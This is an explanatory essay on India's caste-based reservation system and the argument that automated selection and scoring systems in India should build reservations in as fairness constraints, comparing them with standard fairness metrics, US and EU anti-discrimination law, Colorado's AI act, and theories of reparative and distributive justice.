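# India's reservation system as a model for fairness constraints in automated systems

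## Caste, reservations and measures of algorithmic fairness

Reservations are Indian legal rules that set aside a share of government jobs, college places and legislative seats for members of named groups. Most of these groups ranked low in the caste order or stood outside it, and they make up roughly three quarters of the population. Some AI researchers now argue that reservations should be the model of fairness for automated systems used in India, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Engineers usually approach fairness differently, by comparing a system's statistics across groups and adjusting the system until a chosen statistic is equal.

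### Caste and the groups outside it

A caste is a hereditary group whose members marry among themselves and which holds a rank relative to other such groups. Deshpande's *Caste, Class and Stratification in India* distinguishes two Indian terms that are both translated as "caste". *Varna* is an ancient division of Hindu society into priests, warriors, traders and menial workers, while *jati* refers to the 4,000 to 6,000 groups that make up the caste system today. Ritual purity determines the highest and lowest ranks. Brahmins, the priestly groups, rank highest everywhere, and groups whose traditional work brought them into contact with corpses, dead animals or human waste rank lowest everywhere. Jatis in between dispute their rank, and one that dominates in one state may be much less important in another.

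Ambedkar (1916), in *Castes in India*, compared four earlier scholars' definitions of caste and concluded that endogamy, marriage only within the group, was the one feature peculiar to it. When intermarriage is forbidden, membership passes only by birth. He attributed ideas of pollution to the top caste being a priestly one, and he saw the refusal to eat with outsiders as an effect of the group's closure, not its cause. Ambedkar, who was himself from an untouchable caste, later chaired the committee that drafted India's Constitution.

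Untouchability is the practice of treating the lowest groups as a source of pollution. Before independence in 1947, other Hindus believed that the touch or even the shadow of people from these groups defiled them. They made these people live in hamlets outside the village, barred them from temples and fought to keep them away from shared wells. The practice is now a crime but persists, and Deshpande identifies it and endogamy as the two main mechanisms that reproduce caste today. Many people from these groups call themselves Dalits, from a word for "oppressed" or "broken people". Adivasis belong to tribal communities distinct from Hindu caste society, many of which have their own languages and religions.

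Indian law lists Dalit castes in one official schedule as Scheduled Castes (SC) and Adivasi communities in another as Scheduled Tribes (ST). Other Backward Classes (OBC) is a large, mixed category of castes and communities that ranked low but did not suffer untouchability. The newest category, Economically Weaker Sections (EWS), covers people who belong to none of the other three and whose annual income is below 800,000 rupees.

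### The reserved shares and their legal basis

*Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2019) gives the shares for central government jobs and university places. The population figures beside them are from Deshpande, who takes them from a national labour survey of 2021–22.

| Category | Share of population | Share of places |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 20.0% | 15% |
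| ST | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| OBC | 45.8% | 27% |
| EWS | part of the remaining 24.4% | 10% |
| Open places | everyone may compete | 40.5% |

Applicants of any caste can win open places. Under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, an SC applicant who wins one on marks does not use up an SC place. The shares reserved for SCs, STs and OBCs are each smaller than the group's share of the population, and the gap is much larger for OBCs. Its exact size is unknown because the 2001 and 2011 censuses did not count OBCs and the government has postponed the 2021 census to 2027.

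The familiar percentages also apply to only some posts. The Department of Personnel and Training's *Compendium of Instructions on Reservation in Appointments* (2022) applies them to nationwide recruitment by open competition, which in practice mostly means a written examination. For junior posts that draw local applicants, the SC and ST shares are based on the state's population, so SCs get 29% in Punjab and STs 45% in Mizoram. Reservation in promotions covers SCs and STs but not OBCs. States set the percentages for their own jobs and colleges, and Tamil Nadu reserves 69%.

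The reservation system is based on a few constitutional clauses, which the West Bengal government reprints in *Special Provisions of the Constitution of India*. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate on grounds that include caste. Clause 15(4), added later, provides that the article does not prevent special provision for the advancement of SCs, STs and "socially and educationally backward classes". Article 16 promises equal opportunity in public employment, and clause 16(4) lets the state reserve posts for any backward class that, in the state's opinion, "is not adequately represented" in its services. Article 17 abolishes untouchability. Article 46 directs the state to promote the educational and economic interests of the "weaker sections" and to protect them from social injustice.

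Articles 15(4) and 16(4) allow the state to reserve college places and jobs but do not require it to. Articles 330 and 332, by contrast, require legislative seats to be reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, as nearly as possible in proportion to their population. Article 16(4) bases reservation on a group's present representation and does not mention past injury.

Quotas are older than these clauses. The ruler of the princely state of Kolhapur introduced a 50% reservation in 1902, and the elected government of Madras issued its own reservation order in 1921. In 1932 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed that what officials called the "depressed classes" should elect some legislators from constituencies in which only they could vote. Gandhi fasted in protest, and he and Ambedkar settled on the Poona Pact, which kept a single Hindu electorate but reserved more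 seats within it. The Constitution of 1950 continued reservations for SCs and STs.

Reservations for OBCs came later. A commission under B. P. Mandal scored castes and communities for backwardness, estimated from the 1931 census that OBCs made up 52% of the population, and in 1980 recommended a 27% quota. The central government did not announce until 1990 that it would adopt the quota for its own jobs. In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the plan and capped reservations at 50%, just above the combined 49.5% for SCs, STs and OBCs. Parliament passed a law in 2006 to extend the OBC quota to central colleges and universities, and admissions under it began in 2008. The Government of India (2019) applied the EWS quota to central vacancies notified from 1 February 2019. This raised the total to 59.5%, and the Supreme Court upheld the EWS quota in 2022.

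### How an automated selection system works

An automated selection system uses a score and a threshold to turn records about people into decisions. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, sets out the steps formally. A college, for example, holds data on each applicant, X, such as school marks and entrance test results. Its records of past students also include an outcome, Y, which is 1 if the student finished the degree and 0 if not. A learning algorithm searches the past records for patterns that link X to Y. It then gives each new applicant a score, R, ideally the probability that someone with those data will finish. The college picks a threshold and admits everyone above it. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for "admit" and 0 for "reject". If the number of places is fixed, the threshold is the score at which they run out.

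Mistakes have costs: the college may admit someone who drops out, or reject someone who would have finished. A loss function, ℓ, puts a number on each kind of mistake, and the designers look for the rule with the lowest expected loss. A fairness constraint is a condition on outcomes for groups that the system must satisfy while it pursues this main goal. With A for the applicant's group, the task becomes:

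minimise E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)], subject to a condition on how Ŷ or R may vary with A

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that the college can meet some fairness conditions without retraining its model. It can apply a different threshold to each group's existing scores, in some cases deciding partly at random for applicants near the threshold.

Deleting the group label from the data is no substitute for a fairness constraint, because a learning algorithm will reconstruct the label from many small clues in the remaining data if they improve its predictions. In India, a surname, home village and school name may together reveal a good deal about caste.

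### Four measures of fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 180 places. Group a has 800 applicants, of whom 400 would finish the degree. Group b has 200, of whom 50 would finish.

*Demographic parity* asks for equal selection rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The college would admit 18% of each group, 144 people from a and 36 from b. One defence of the measure is that all groups have an equal claim to the places. Hardt and colleagues consider the measure seriously flawed. A college could choose carefully in group a and almost at random in group b, and the percentages would still match. The students chosen from group b would then do badly, giving the group a poor record because of the college's carelessness. A perfect predictor would also violate the measure whenever the groups finish at different rates, as they do here.

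*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, asks for equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group, meaning those for whom Y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Of the applicants, 450 would finish. If the college could identify them perfectly, it would admit 40% of those in each group, or 160 from a and 20 from b.

*Equalised odds* is stricter. It asks for equal rates among the qualified and also among the unqualified:

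P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

If the college added 20 places and gave them all to people from group a who would drop out, equal opportunity would still hold but equalised odds would not.

*Calibration* concerns the score and not the decision. It asks a given score to mean the same chance of success in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

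In every group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should finish. Ordinary training often gets close to this, as long as group membership can be determined from the data.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration and equal error rates are almost never possible together. Their leading example was COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant in the United States will reoffend. Critics had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, which is compatible with others' reply that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

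The college example is enough to show the proof. Kleinberg and colleagues define equal treatment as giving those who would finish the same average score, u, in both groups, and those who would not finish the same average score, v, in both groups. Calibration requires the average score of a whole group to equal the share of it that would finish. In group a that share is one half, so ½u + ½v = ½, which gives v = 1 − u. In group b it is one quarter, so ¼u + ¾v = ¼, which gives v = (1 − u)/3. Both equations hold only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means the score never errs. The conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or the groups succeed at the same rate, and neither is likely where one group has had worse schools for generations.

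Somebody therefore has to choose among the measures on grounds other than mathematics. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome, and decision or score, and not on how the groups came to differ. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different underlying causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can distinguish them.

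Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration also depend on the outcome Y. If applicants from group b would drop out more often because they cannot afford to stay, or because of how others treat them at college, then Y already contains part of the disadvantage. A college that equalises admission rates among those who "would finish" carries that part into its admissions decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Classification*, and add that where nobody can agree on an adequate target, it may be right not to use such a system at all.

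A reservation starts from a share set by law. If group b were the Scheduled Castes, a 15% share would reserve 27 of the 180 places for its members, in addition to any open places they won on their scores. That is more than the 20 places they got under equal opportunity and fewer than the 36 under demographic parity. The 27 would not change if twice as many people from the group applied, or if half as many were likely to finish. The law names the group for reasons that lie in the history of caste. Such a rule can be written as a condition on Ŷ and A, and a computer can minimise loss subject to it. That leaves open whether the rule would still be a reservation, and whether a system that followed it would reflect a different idea of justice from one that equalises rates.

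## The argument that fair AI in India should follow the reservation system

### Origins of the proposal

The proposal came from researchers at Google. In a short workshop paper, *Non-portability of Algorithmic Fairness in India*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2020) argued that fairness methods developed in the West would not transfer easily to India. They listed reservations, which they called "restorative justice initiatives", among the things these methods left out. Restorative justice repairs harm through a process that involves the people harmed, those responsible and their community. Whether reservations fit that description is open to dispute.

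The full results appeared a few months later in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), which reported interviews with 36 people: 11 computer scientists, nine activists, six specialists in law and public policy, and ten others from fields such as sociology and economics. Nearly all of them discussed reservations as a way to make algorithms fair in India.

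That near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers sought out people who had worked for at least ten years on social justice or with marginalised communities, and found some of them through personal contacts. They also asked about Indian laws and policies on fairness, which are hard to discuss without mentioning reservations. The interviews show that experts on Indian inequality connect reservations with fair AI, but not how many Indians would want software to apply quotas.

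Reservations also take up only one paragraph of the paper's findings. Most of the rest concerns unreliable data, developers who hold Indian users to lower standards of care, and officials who adopt AI too readily. Popular lending apps, for example, treated people as good borrowers if they phoned their parents daily, stored more than 58 contacts and played car-racing games. Some women expected the software to be biased against them, so they took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives, and the men got the repayment record. Reserving a share of loans for women would not correct those records, and Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's outputs to India could be "window dressing".

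A second group at Google, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, made the stronger claim in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), a paper on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They wrote that fairness interventions in this field "should conform to these established measures", meaning reservations, and that the Indian philosophy of fairness is "rooted in social restorative justice". It is unclear how a program that translates letters or judges the tone of reviews would conform, since it has no places to allocate. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*, a shorter paper from later in 2022, makes a milder request, asking researchers working on education and government jobs to "consider how" their interventions would operate alongside reservations.

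The idea has since appeared in legal research. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, compared American law on software that predicts reoffending with the law of other countries. For India, they added caste to the characteristics that call for equal statistics across groups, citing reservations as the reason. This treats reservations as another group metric, although they do not equalise selection rates.

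None of these papers gives a procedure for building a reservation into a model. The nearest technical problem that Sambasivan and colleagues name is "matching under distributional constraints", which means assigning people to places when rules set how many from each group a place may or must take. Indian undergraduate admissions already do this through a joint process that fills hundreds of programmes at dozens of institutions using test scores, applicants' ranked preferences and quotas. Economists had studied the problem for years, but AI fairness researchers had paid it little attention.

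### The argument step by step

The papers make their case in scattered remarks. Put together, the remarks amount to this:

1. Fairness metrics carry Western legal and philosophical assumptions.
2. India has its own settled idea of justice, which is restorative and takes the form of reservations.
3. An automated system should follow the justice norms of the society it serves.
4. Therefore, automated systems used in India should build in reservations.

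The conclusion can mean two things. The first is only that software must not undo a reservation the law already requires. Hardly anyone would object to that, because a public college that let a program ignore its SC places would be breaking the law. The second, more controversial meaning is that systems should set aside jobs, loans or other benefits even where no law requires it. This claim needs all three premises.

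### The American sources of fairness metrics

Sambasivan and colleagues note that early research on fair algorithms dealt with policing, criminal risk scores, housing, loans and education in the United States, and borrowed terms such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity" from US law. Disparate impact is the disproportionate harm that an apparently neutral rule does to one group. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting it in hiring, under which an employer may have to justify its test if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Demographic parity also compares selection rates between groups, but requires them to be equal.

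Equal opportunity also has an American origin. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists argued over whether admission and employment tests were fair to black applicants. In 1973 one of them, Nancy Cole, proposed the same condition that Hardt and colleagues later proposed for algorithms. Calibration came from weather forecasting, where forecasters used it to check whether it rained on 70% of the days they had given a 70% chance of rain.

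So premise 1 is largely right about where the metrics came from but less accurate about what they express, because American law does not require equal rates and may even forbid a system from enforcing them. Nguyen and colleagues connect group metrics to the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which entitles everyone to "the equal protection of the laws". But they also cite *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid simply because it affects a greater proportion of one race than of another.

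A bank can satisfy the equal opportunity metric by setting a lower credit-score threshold for black applicants than for white ones. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) compared this with a University of Michigan admissions system that gave under-represented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Lowering a threshold by 20 points has the same effect as adding a 20-point bonus, so the standard technique for satisfying equal opportunity, a supposedly American metric, may be illegal in the United States.

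The philosophical half of the premise is weaker. Sambasivan and colleagues report that other scholars have connected the metrics with egalitarianism, consequentialism (the view that only results matter morally) and the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. These theories disagree, and a metric that fits all of them relies on few assumptions specific to any one of them.

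A purely American origin would not make a metric wrong for India. Indian judges have themselves borrowed the underlying idea from abroad. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the Supreme Court of India used a test from a Canadian case to hold that the army's criteria for granting women officers permanent commissions were indirectly discriminatory, although nobody had shown an intention to discriminate.

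The interviews offer a better reason to doubt the metrics. A metric calculated from records is reliable only if each record belongs to one person and the relevant people are in the data. In India women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer survey questions on women's behalf. At the time of the study, half the population had no internet access. A system could show perfect parity among the people it had recorded and still leave out most of a village. A reservation is less exposed to this problem because it needs only proof of each applicant's category and a count of places, not a prediction of who will succeed. However, this argument depends on gaps in the data, so it would apply equally in any country with similar gaps.

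### Western and Indian ideas of justice

Premise 2 relies on a contrast between India and the West, and Ambedkar is the main figure on the Indian side. Sambasivan and colleagues describe his movement as rooted in social justice, "distinct from" Rawls's distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out benefits and burdens. Ambedkar's education complicates this contrast. He studied at Columbia University in New York from 1913 to 1916 and attended classes taught by John Dewey, an American philosopher who saw democracy as a shared way of life and not only a form of government. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), his best-known attack on the caste order, Ambedkar called Dewey a teacher to whom he owed much.

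But in a 1954 radio talk, Ambedkar said that he had derived his social philosophy of liberty, equality and fraternity from the teachings of the Buddha, not from the French Revolution. Sambasivan and colleagues could cite the talk as evidence of an independent Indian tradition, and it may be, but an Indian source would not make these principles exclusively Indian. All three appear in the preamble to India's Constitution, and they are also the principles of the French Republic.

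Article 16 of the Constitution combines the two sides of the supposed contrast by promising equal opportunity and permitting reservations. When the drafters debated this in 1948, Ambedkar told them that reservations would destroy the general rule of equal opportunity unless they were confined to a minority of posts.

India also has more than one tradition to choose from. The 2020 workshop paper lists the justice systems of Adivasi communities, the Hindu ideas of *dharma* (social duty) and *karma* (action), and the *sanghas*, or Buddhist communities, that Ambedkar admired. It adds that Dalits sometimes reject the Hindu ideas for reinforcing hierarchy. It is difficult to draw from these traditions a single "philosophy of fairness in India", to use Bhatt and colleagues' phrase.

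Psychological evidence for a divide is mixed as well. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of children in seven countries, including India. Children in all seven disliked getting less than another child. Dislike of getting more than another child was more common in the West, but the study found it in Uganda as well as in Canada and the United States. The study did not test attitudes to quotas.

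Other countries use quotas too. Since 2012 Brazil has required its federal universities to reserve half their places for pupils from state schools, with some of these set aside for black, mixed-race and indigenous applicants. Germany requires employers with 20 or more staff to give 5% of their jobs to severely disabled people or pay a levy, and Norway sets a minimum of about 40% for each sex on the boards of its larger public companies. Sambasivan and colleagues mention past quotas in the United States, some of which were designed to keep people out, such as university limits on Jewish students.

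Indians have never agreed about reservations. In 1951 the Supreme Court struck down the Madras order that divided college places among communities, and Parliament responded by adding Article 15(4) to the Constitution. In 1990 students demonstrated against the OBC quota in government jobs, and some set themselves on fire. In 2006 medical students went on strike when the government extended the quota to central colleges. Opponents have usually appealed to merit and to equal treatment of individuals, and so many Indians hold those values that it would be odd to call them foreign.

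The likely reply is that a norm can be settled in law while people still argue about it, and reservations have outlasted many changes of government and court challenges. This reply is fair, but it supports only a modest form of premise 2, that India has a long-standing legal commitment to reservations. It does not support the larger claim that reservations express how Indians in general understand justice.

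### Law, justice and the reach of reservations

The argument now depends more on premise 3, which must justify holding software to a legal commitment. Taken literally, the premise would also support caste discrimination, because caste is itself an Indian norm. A matchmaking website that hid Dalit profiles from Brahmin users would be following the preferences of many of its customers. Bhatt and colleagues obviously do not want that, and would say they mean the norms of *justice* stated in India's Constitution, not whatever is customary.

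But what is legal can differ from what is just. If Parliament abolished reservations tomorrow, the amended premise would require engineers to remove them from their systems, although Dalits would be no better off than the day before. Whether people think reservations are just or unjust, they will want a reason for them that doesn't depend on their being law.

Bhatt and colleagues' warning against "value imposition" is a respectable answer. Engineers at an American company have no authority to decide what Indians owe one another. Following the Constitution is better than following the engineers' own preferences, because the Constitution at least came out of a public process in which some of the excluded groups had representatives. This is a good argument for obeying Indian law where it applies but a poor one for going beyond it, since a company that invented its own caste quota would be making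 the kind of choice that Bhatt and colleagues warn against.

The scope of the law therefore matters. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a study of how economists can help improve public institutions, describes reservations as covering public jobs and places at public schools. Since 2005 the Constitution has also allowed the state to make special provision for admissions to private colleges, except those run by religious or linguistic minorities. Private employers generally have no duty to reserve jobs for SCs, STs or OBCs. Politicians have often proposed such a duty, and in the mid-2000s industry associations responded with voluntary codes. No general reservation applies to customers of a private lender or users of a chatbot.

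| Use of an automated system | Does an Indian reservation normally apply? |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for central government jobs | Yes |
| Allocating places at public colleges | Yes |
| Allocating places at private colleges | Sometimes, depending on the law that covers the college |
| Screening applicants for a private company | No |
| Scoring borrowers for a private lender | No |
| Answering questions or translating text | No |

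Many of the systems that worry Sambasivan and colleagues belong in the lower half of the table. They could reply that caste exclusion also occurs where the law doesn't require reservations. Their paper cites research on caste bias in private job applications and in farm loans, and if exclusion justifies a quota in a government office, it seems to justify one in a bank. This may well be the best case for the strong conclusion. But it rests on the facts of exclusion and would be just as good if no Indian had ever thought of reservations, so it doesn't need the appeal to Indian norms in premises 2 and 3.

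A private system would also have to know who belongs to which group. *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021) explains that applicants in the public system must submit information about their membership to claim a reserved place, so anyone who prefers not to declare a caste can compete for an open place instead. A lender that collects no such information would have to ask customers their caste or guess it from their surnames. Sambasivan and colleagues leave the risks of identifying caste in models to further research.

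### Quotas in American and European law

Under premise 3, a system should follow the norms of the society it serves. A company that sells the same product in many countries would therefore also need to vary its fairness constraints, because a program that reserves places in India must not do so in the United States.

The US Supreme Court first rejected a university quota in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), after a medical school had set aside 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Justice Powell, whose opinion decided the case, rejected discrimination by society at large as a justification, calling it "an amorphous concept of injury". Indian reservations rest on that kind of injury, since a college reserves places for Dalits whether or not it ever mistreated them. Powell did accept student diversity as a goal, and for decades universities could consider race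 as one factor in a flexible assessment of each applicant. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which ended the practice in nearly all of higher education.

Three years before that ruling, Ho and Xiang had already concluded that the university diversity cases were useless for algorithms. Those cases demanded individual, flexible judgement, but a program can favour a group only by giving it a definite weight. Ho and Xiang instead recommended cases on government contracts, in which courts had allowed a public body to use explicit numerical preferences, such as accepting somewhat higher bids from minority-owned firms, if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it had contributed to the disparity.

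The body would typically compare minority firms' share of qualified contractors with their share of contracts, then match the remedy to the discrimination it could demonstrate. Ho and Xiang apply this method to Michigan's 20 points. If the university could show that its past practices, such as preferring the children of former students, had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for giving them 20 points.

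This route is much narrower than a reservation. A new company has no past discrimination to cite, and an agency that trains a hiring program on another firm's biased data would struggle to prove its own responsibility for the result. Ho and Xiang concede that their approach would leave many biased outcomes without a remedy. The approach survived the Harvard ruling in principle, because the court still recognised remedying specific, identified discrimination as a valid purpose. Within a month, though, a federal court in Tennessee stopped the government from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged when deciding which small firms could compete for reserved contracts.

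European Union law is more permissive, but it still does not allow an Indian-style rule. Nguyen and colleagues describe its two basic prohibitions. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another on a ground such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and it is lawful only if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Member states may also take "positive action" to compensate for a group's disadvantages.

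The EU's Court of Justice set limits on positive action in cases about women's jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because a man could still be chosen if there were specific reasons in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a woman over a better-qualified man. India's reserved places regularly go to people with lower scores than some who are rejected, so a European public employer that copied the system for women would probably lose in court. EU law gives governments more freedom over disability, which is why Germany can have its 5% rule.

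### Colorado's exemption for redressing discrimination

Colorado wrote an exception for group-conscious AI into a general law on automated decisions. Its 2024 act required companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024) left out systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A university could have used software to find and invite more applicants from an excluded group, but the exception did not cover reserving places for them.

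Even this drew a constitutional challenge. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises the company's objection that the exemption wrote racial classifications into law without a compelling justification. The US Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the act authorised discrimination through the exemption and compelled it by making companies liable for disparate impact. If courts accepted the second argument, a law that made companies correct unequal outcomes between groups would be as vulnerable as one that made them reserve places.

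Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), before the original duties took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) reenacted the relevant part of the state code with amendments, so any protection for systems that redress past discrimination now depends on the new wording. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a federal proposal still singled out the old act in July, two months after its repeal.

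Companies must comply with the replacement from 1 January 2027. In late October 2026 the state was still consulting on draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The state attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

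## Whether reservations are restorative, reparative or distributive justice

The AI papers that recommend reservations as a model call them restorative. Indian judges more often call them "compensatory" or "reparative", and some philosophers defend them with theories of fair distribution. The label affects who should benefit, because a quota meant to compensate for a wrong should go to the people who suffered it, even if they have since prospered, while one meant to even out shares should go to people who are in need now.

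### Kinds of justice and how to tell them apart

*Distributive justice* concerns fair shares of benefits and burdens. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that shares should be proportional to merit, but noted that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats look to free birth and oligarchs to wealth. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), derived fair shares from the rules people would choose in an imagined agreement. A village council dividing ten acres of spare land, for example, can argue about need or farming skill without asking whether anyone has ever stolen land.

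Aristotle contrasted distributive justice with *corrective justice*, which deals with a wrong between particular people. If a landowner seizes two acres from a neighbour, a judge makes him give them back, even if the neighbour is richer. Only corrective claims depend on someone having done wrong. Without the seizure, the neighbour would have nothing to claim, but a landless family could still ask for some of the spare land.

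*Reparative justice* remedies a past wrong and its lasting effects. It extends the corrective idea to cases where the original parties have died or are too numerous to trace. If the neighbour's grandchildren are poor because the family lost its field, the state might compensate them. Unlike a strictly corrective claim, a reparative claim can be held by people other than the original victim and against parties other than the original wrongdoer.

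*Restorative justice* requires a shared process as well as a repair. The American criminologist Howard Zehr, whose *Changing Lenses* (1990) did much to establish the idea, treats crime as harm to people and relationships. He asks who has been hurt, what they need and who has an obligation to meet those needs. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, describes a process in which everyone affected by an injustice can explain how it harmed them and help to decide on the repair. If a court posted the neighbour a cheque for the full value of the field, the payment would be reparative but not restorative in Zehr's or Braithwaite's sense, because the landowner and the neighbour never had to meet.

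*Substantive equality* is equality of actual standing and chances, which may require unequal treatment. A law that lets anyone buy land treats everyone identically, but a Dalit family stays landless if nobody will sell to it. Even with a fair share of land, the family would lack equal standing if its neighbours still barred it from the temple. Substantive equality is best understood as a goal that people can pursue for distributive or reparative reasons.

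### Applying the tests to reservations

Reservations have little in common with restorative justice. Filling a reserved post doesn't require anyone to identify an offender, arrange a meeting or apologise. The candidate doesn't have to describe any harm, and nobody has to admit to causing it. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission came much closer to restorative justice, and India has held no comparable inquiry into caste. The commission held public hearings where victims of apartheid testified, and it offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes.

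"Restorative" in the AI papers mostly means reparative. Some criminologists define restorative justice more loosely, as any action meant chiefly to repair harm. The papers use the word correctly under that definition, but an engineer can then learn nothing about process from it.

Reservations fit the reparative description better, though not perfectly. The Scheduled Castes qualify because other Hindus wronged them by treating them as untouchable. But nobody has calculated what they lost, and the size of the quota depends on population rather than the severity of the harm. A caste that suffered twice as much as another of the same size adds no more to the quota. Within each group, the places go to the highest-scoring candidates, who are often those least harmed by past discrimination.

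Reservations are also distributive, because they divide a limited number of places. They roughly follow the proportional form that Aristotle described, with population in place of merit. The SCs have about twice as many people as the STs, and their quota is twice as large. OBCs are an exception, because their quota is much smaller relative to their numbers.

A distributive rule can have a reparative purpose. For example, a court that compensates thousands of victims from a limited fund must also decide what share each should fairly get. Sambasivan and colleagues' contrast between Ambedkar's social justice and Rawls's distributive justice is therefore only partly right. The reasons people give for reservations matter more than the form of the rule in deciding which kind of justice they serve.

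### Galanter's three justifications

Marc Galanter, an American scholar of Indian law, called India's preferences "compensatory discrimination". In *The 'Compensatory Discrimination' Theme in the Indian Commitment to Human Rights* (1986), he described them as systematic departures from formal equality and identified three themes in the arguments for them.

The case for reservations has three themes. The first is protection against present discrimination. If an interview panel marks Dalit candidates down without admitting it, or perhaps without noticing it, a reserved place limits the damage. The second is general welfare, which includes bringing groups together, using neglected talent and spreading opportunities more evenly. The third is historical restitution for the accumulated deprivations of the lower castes.

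Different facts would undermine each justification. If interviewers were shown to have become fair, quotas would no longer be needed as protection against bias, but that would not compensate anyone for past wrongs. If a scholarship programme developed more talent than a quota did, a government concerned only with welfare should switch to scholarships. Someone who regards the quota as restitution could object that a debtor still owes a debt even if he finds a better use for the money.

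The sociologist Béteille argues in *Matters of right and of policy* that Indians came to see reservations as a debt only gradually. Under British rule, he writes, caste quotas were a matter of policy, which officials used to balance interests in a society they governed from outside. After independence, people increasingly presented them as owed to disadvantaged communities for past mistreatment. Béteille regrets the change because mandatory quotas left universities little room to design their own programmes. His history is useful, but his choice between policy and right is too narrow, because people can have a right to a fair share without anyone having wronged them. A rights-based quota therefore need not be reparative.

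The welfare justification has a well-developed American counterpart in Anderson's *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny*, which defends affirmative action as a forward-looking remedy for segregation. Anderson argues that this makes better sense of actual practice than compensation does. Integration would also explain some features of the Indian system, including why the state offers places in colleges and offices instead of cash, and why Article 16(4) makes reservations depend on whether a class is adequately represented.

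Indian courts have not settled on one justification for reservations. Surendranath (2013), in *Judicial Discourse on India's Affirmative Action Policies*, argues that the Supreme Court has failed to develop a normative framework for them. He also criticises the Court for treating reservations in higher education and public employment as if they served the same function. The distinction seems important because a college place mainly educates the student who gets it, while a police post also gives a community some share in state power.

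### Ambedkar's arguments

In *Annihilation of Caste*, reprinted in *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (1979), Ambedkar attributed a person's abilities to physical heredity, social inheritance (advantages such as parental care and education) and individual effort. He accepted that it might be just to reward unequal effort. But if birth, family name and inherited wealth also counted, he wrote, the result would be "the selection of the privileged" rather than the able. He added that society would get the most from its members by making them as equal as possible at the start of the race.

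This argument is about fair competition and the use of talent, and does not depend on who wronged whom. Ambedkar proposed ending caste, not a quota. One passage even points away from quotas. He wrote that a statesman deals with too many people to classify each by need or capacity, and must follow the rough rule of treating everyone alike.

In *States and Minorities*, written for a political organisation of the Scheduled Castes, Ambedkar (1947) proposed constitutional safeguards for these castes. He demanded government posts in proportion to their population, subject to minimum qualifications, public money for their higher education, and a commission to settle them on uncultivated state land in villages of their own. Parliament could not have altered these safeguards for 25 years. After that, a change would have required an intervening election and the votes of two-thirds of the lower house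 and two-thirds of its Scheduled Caste members.

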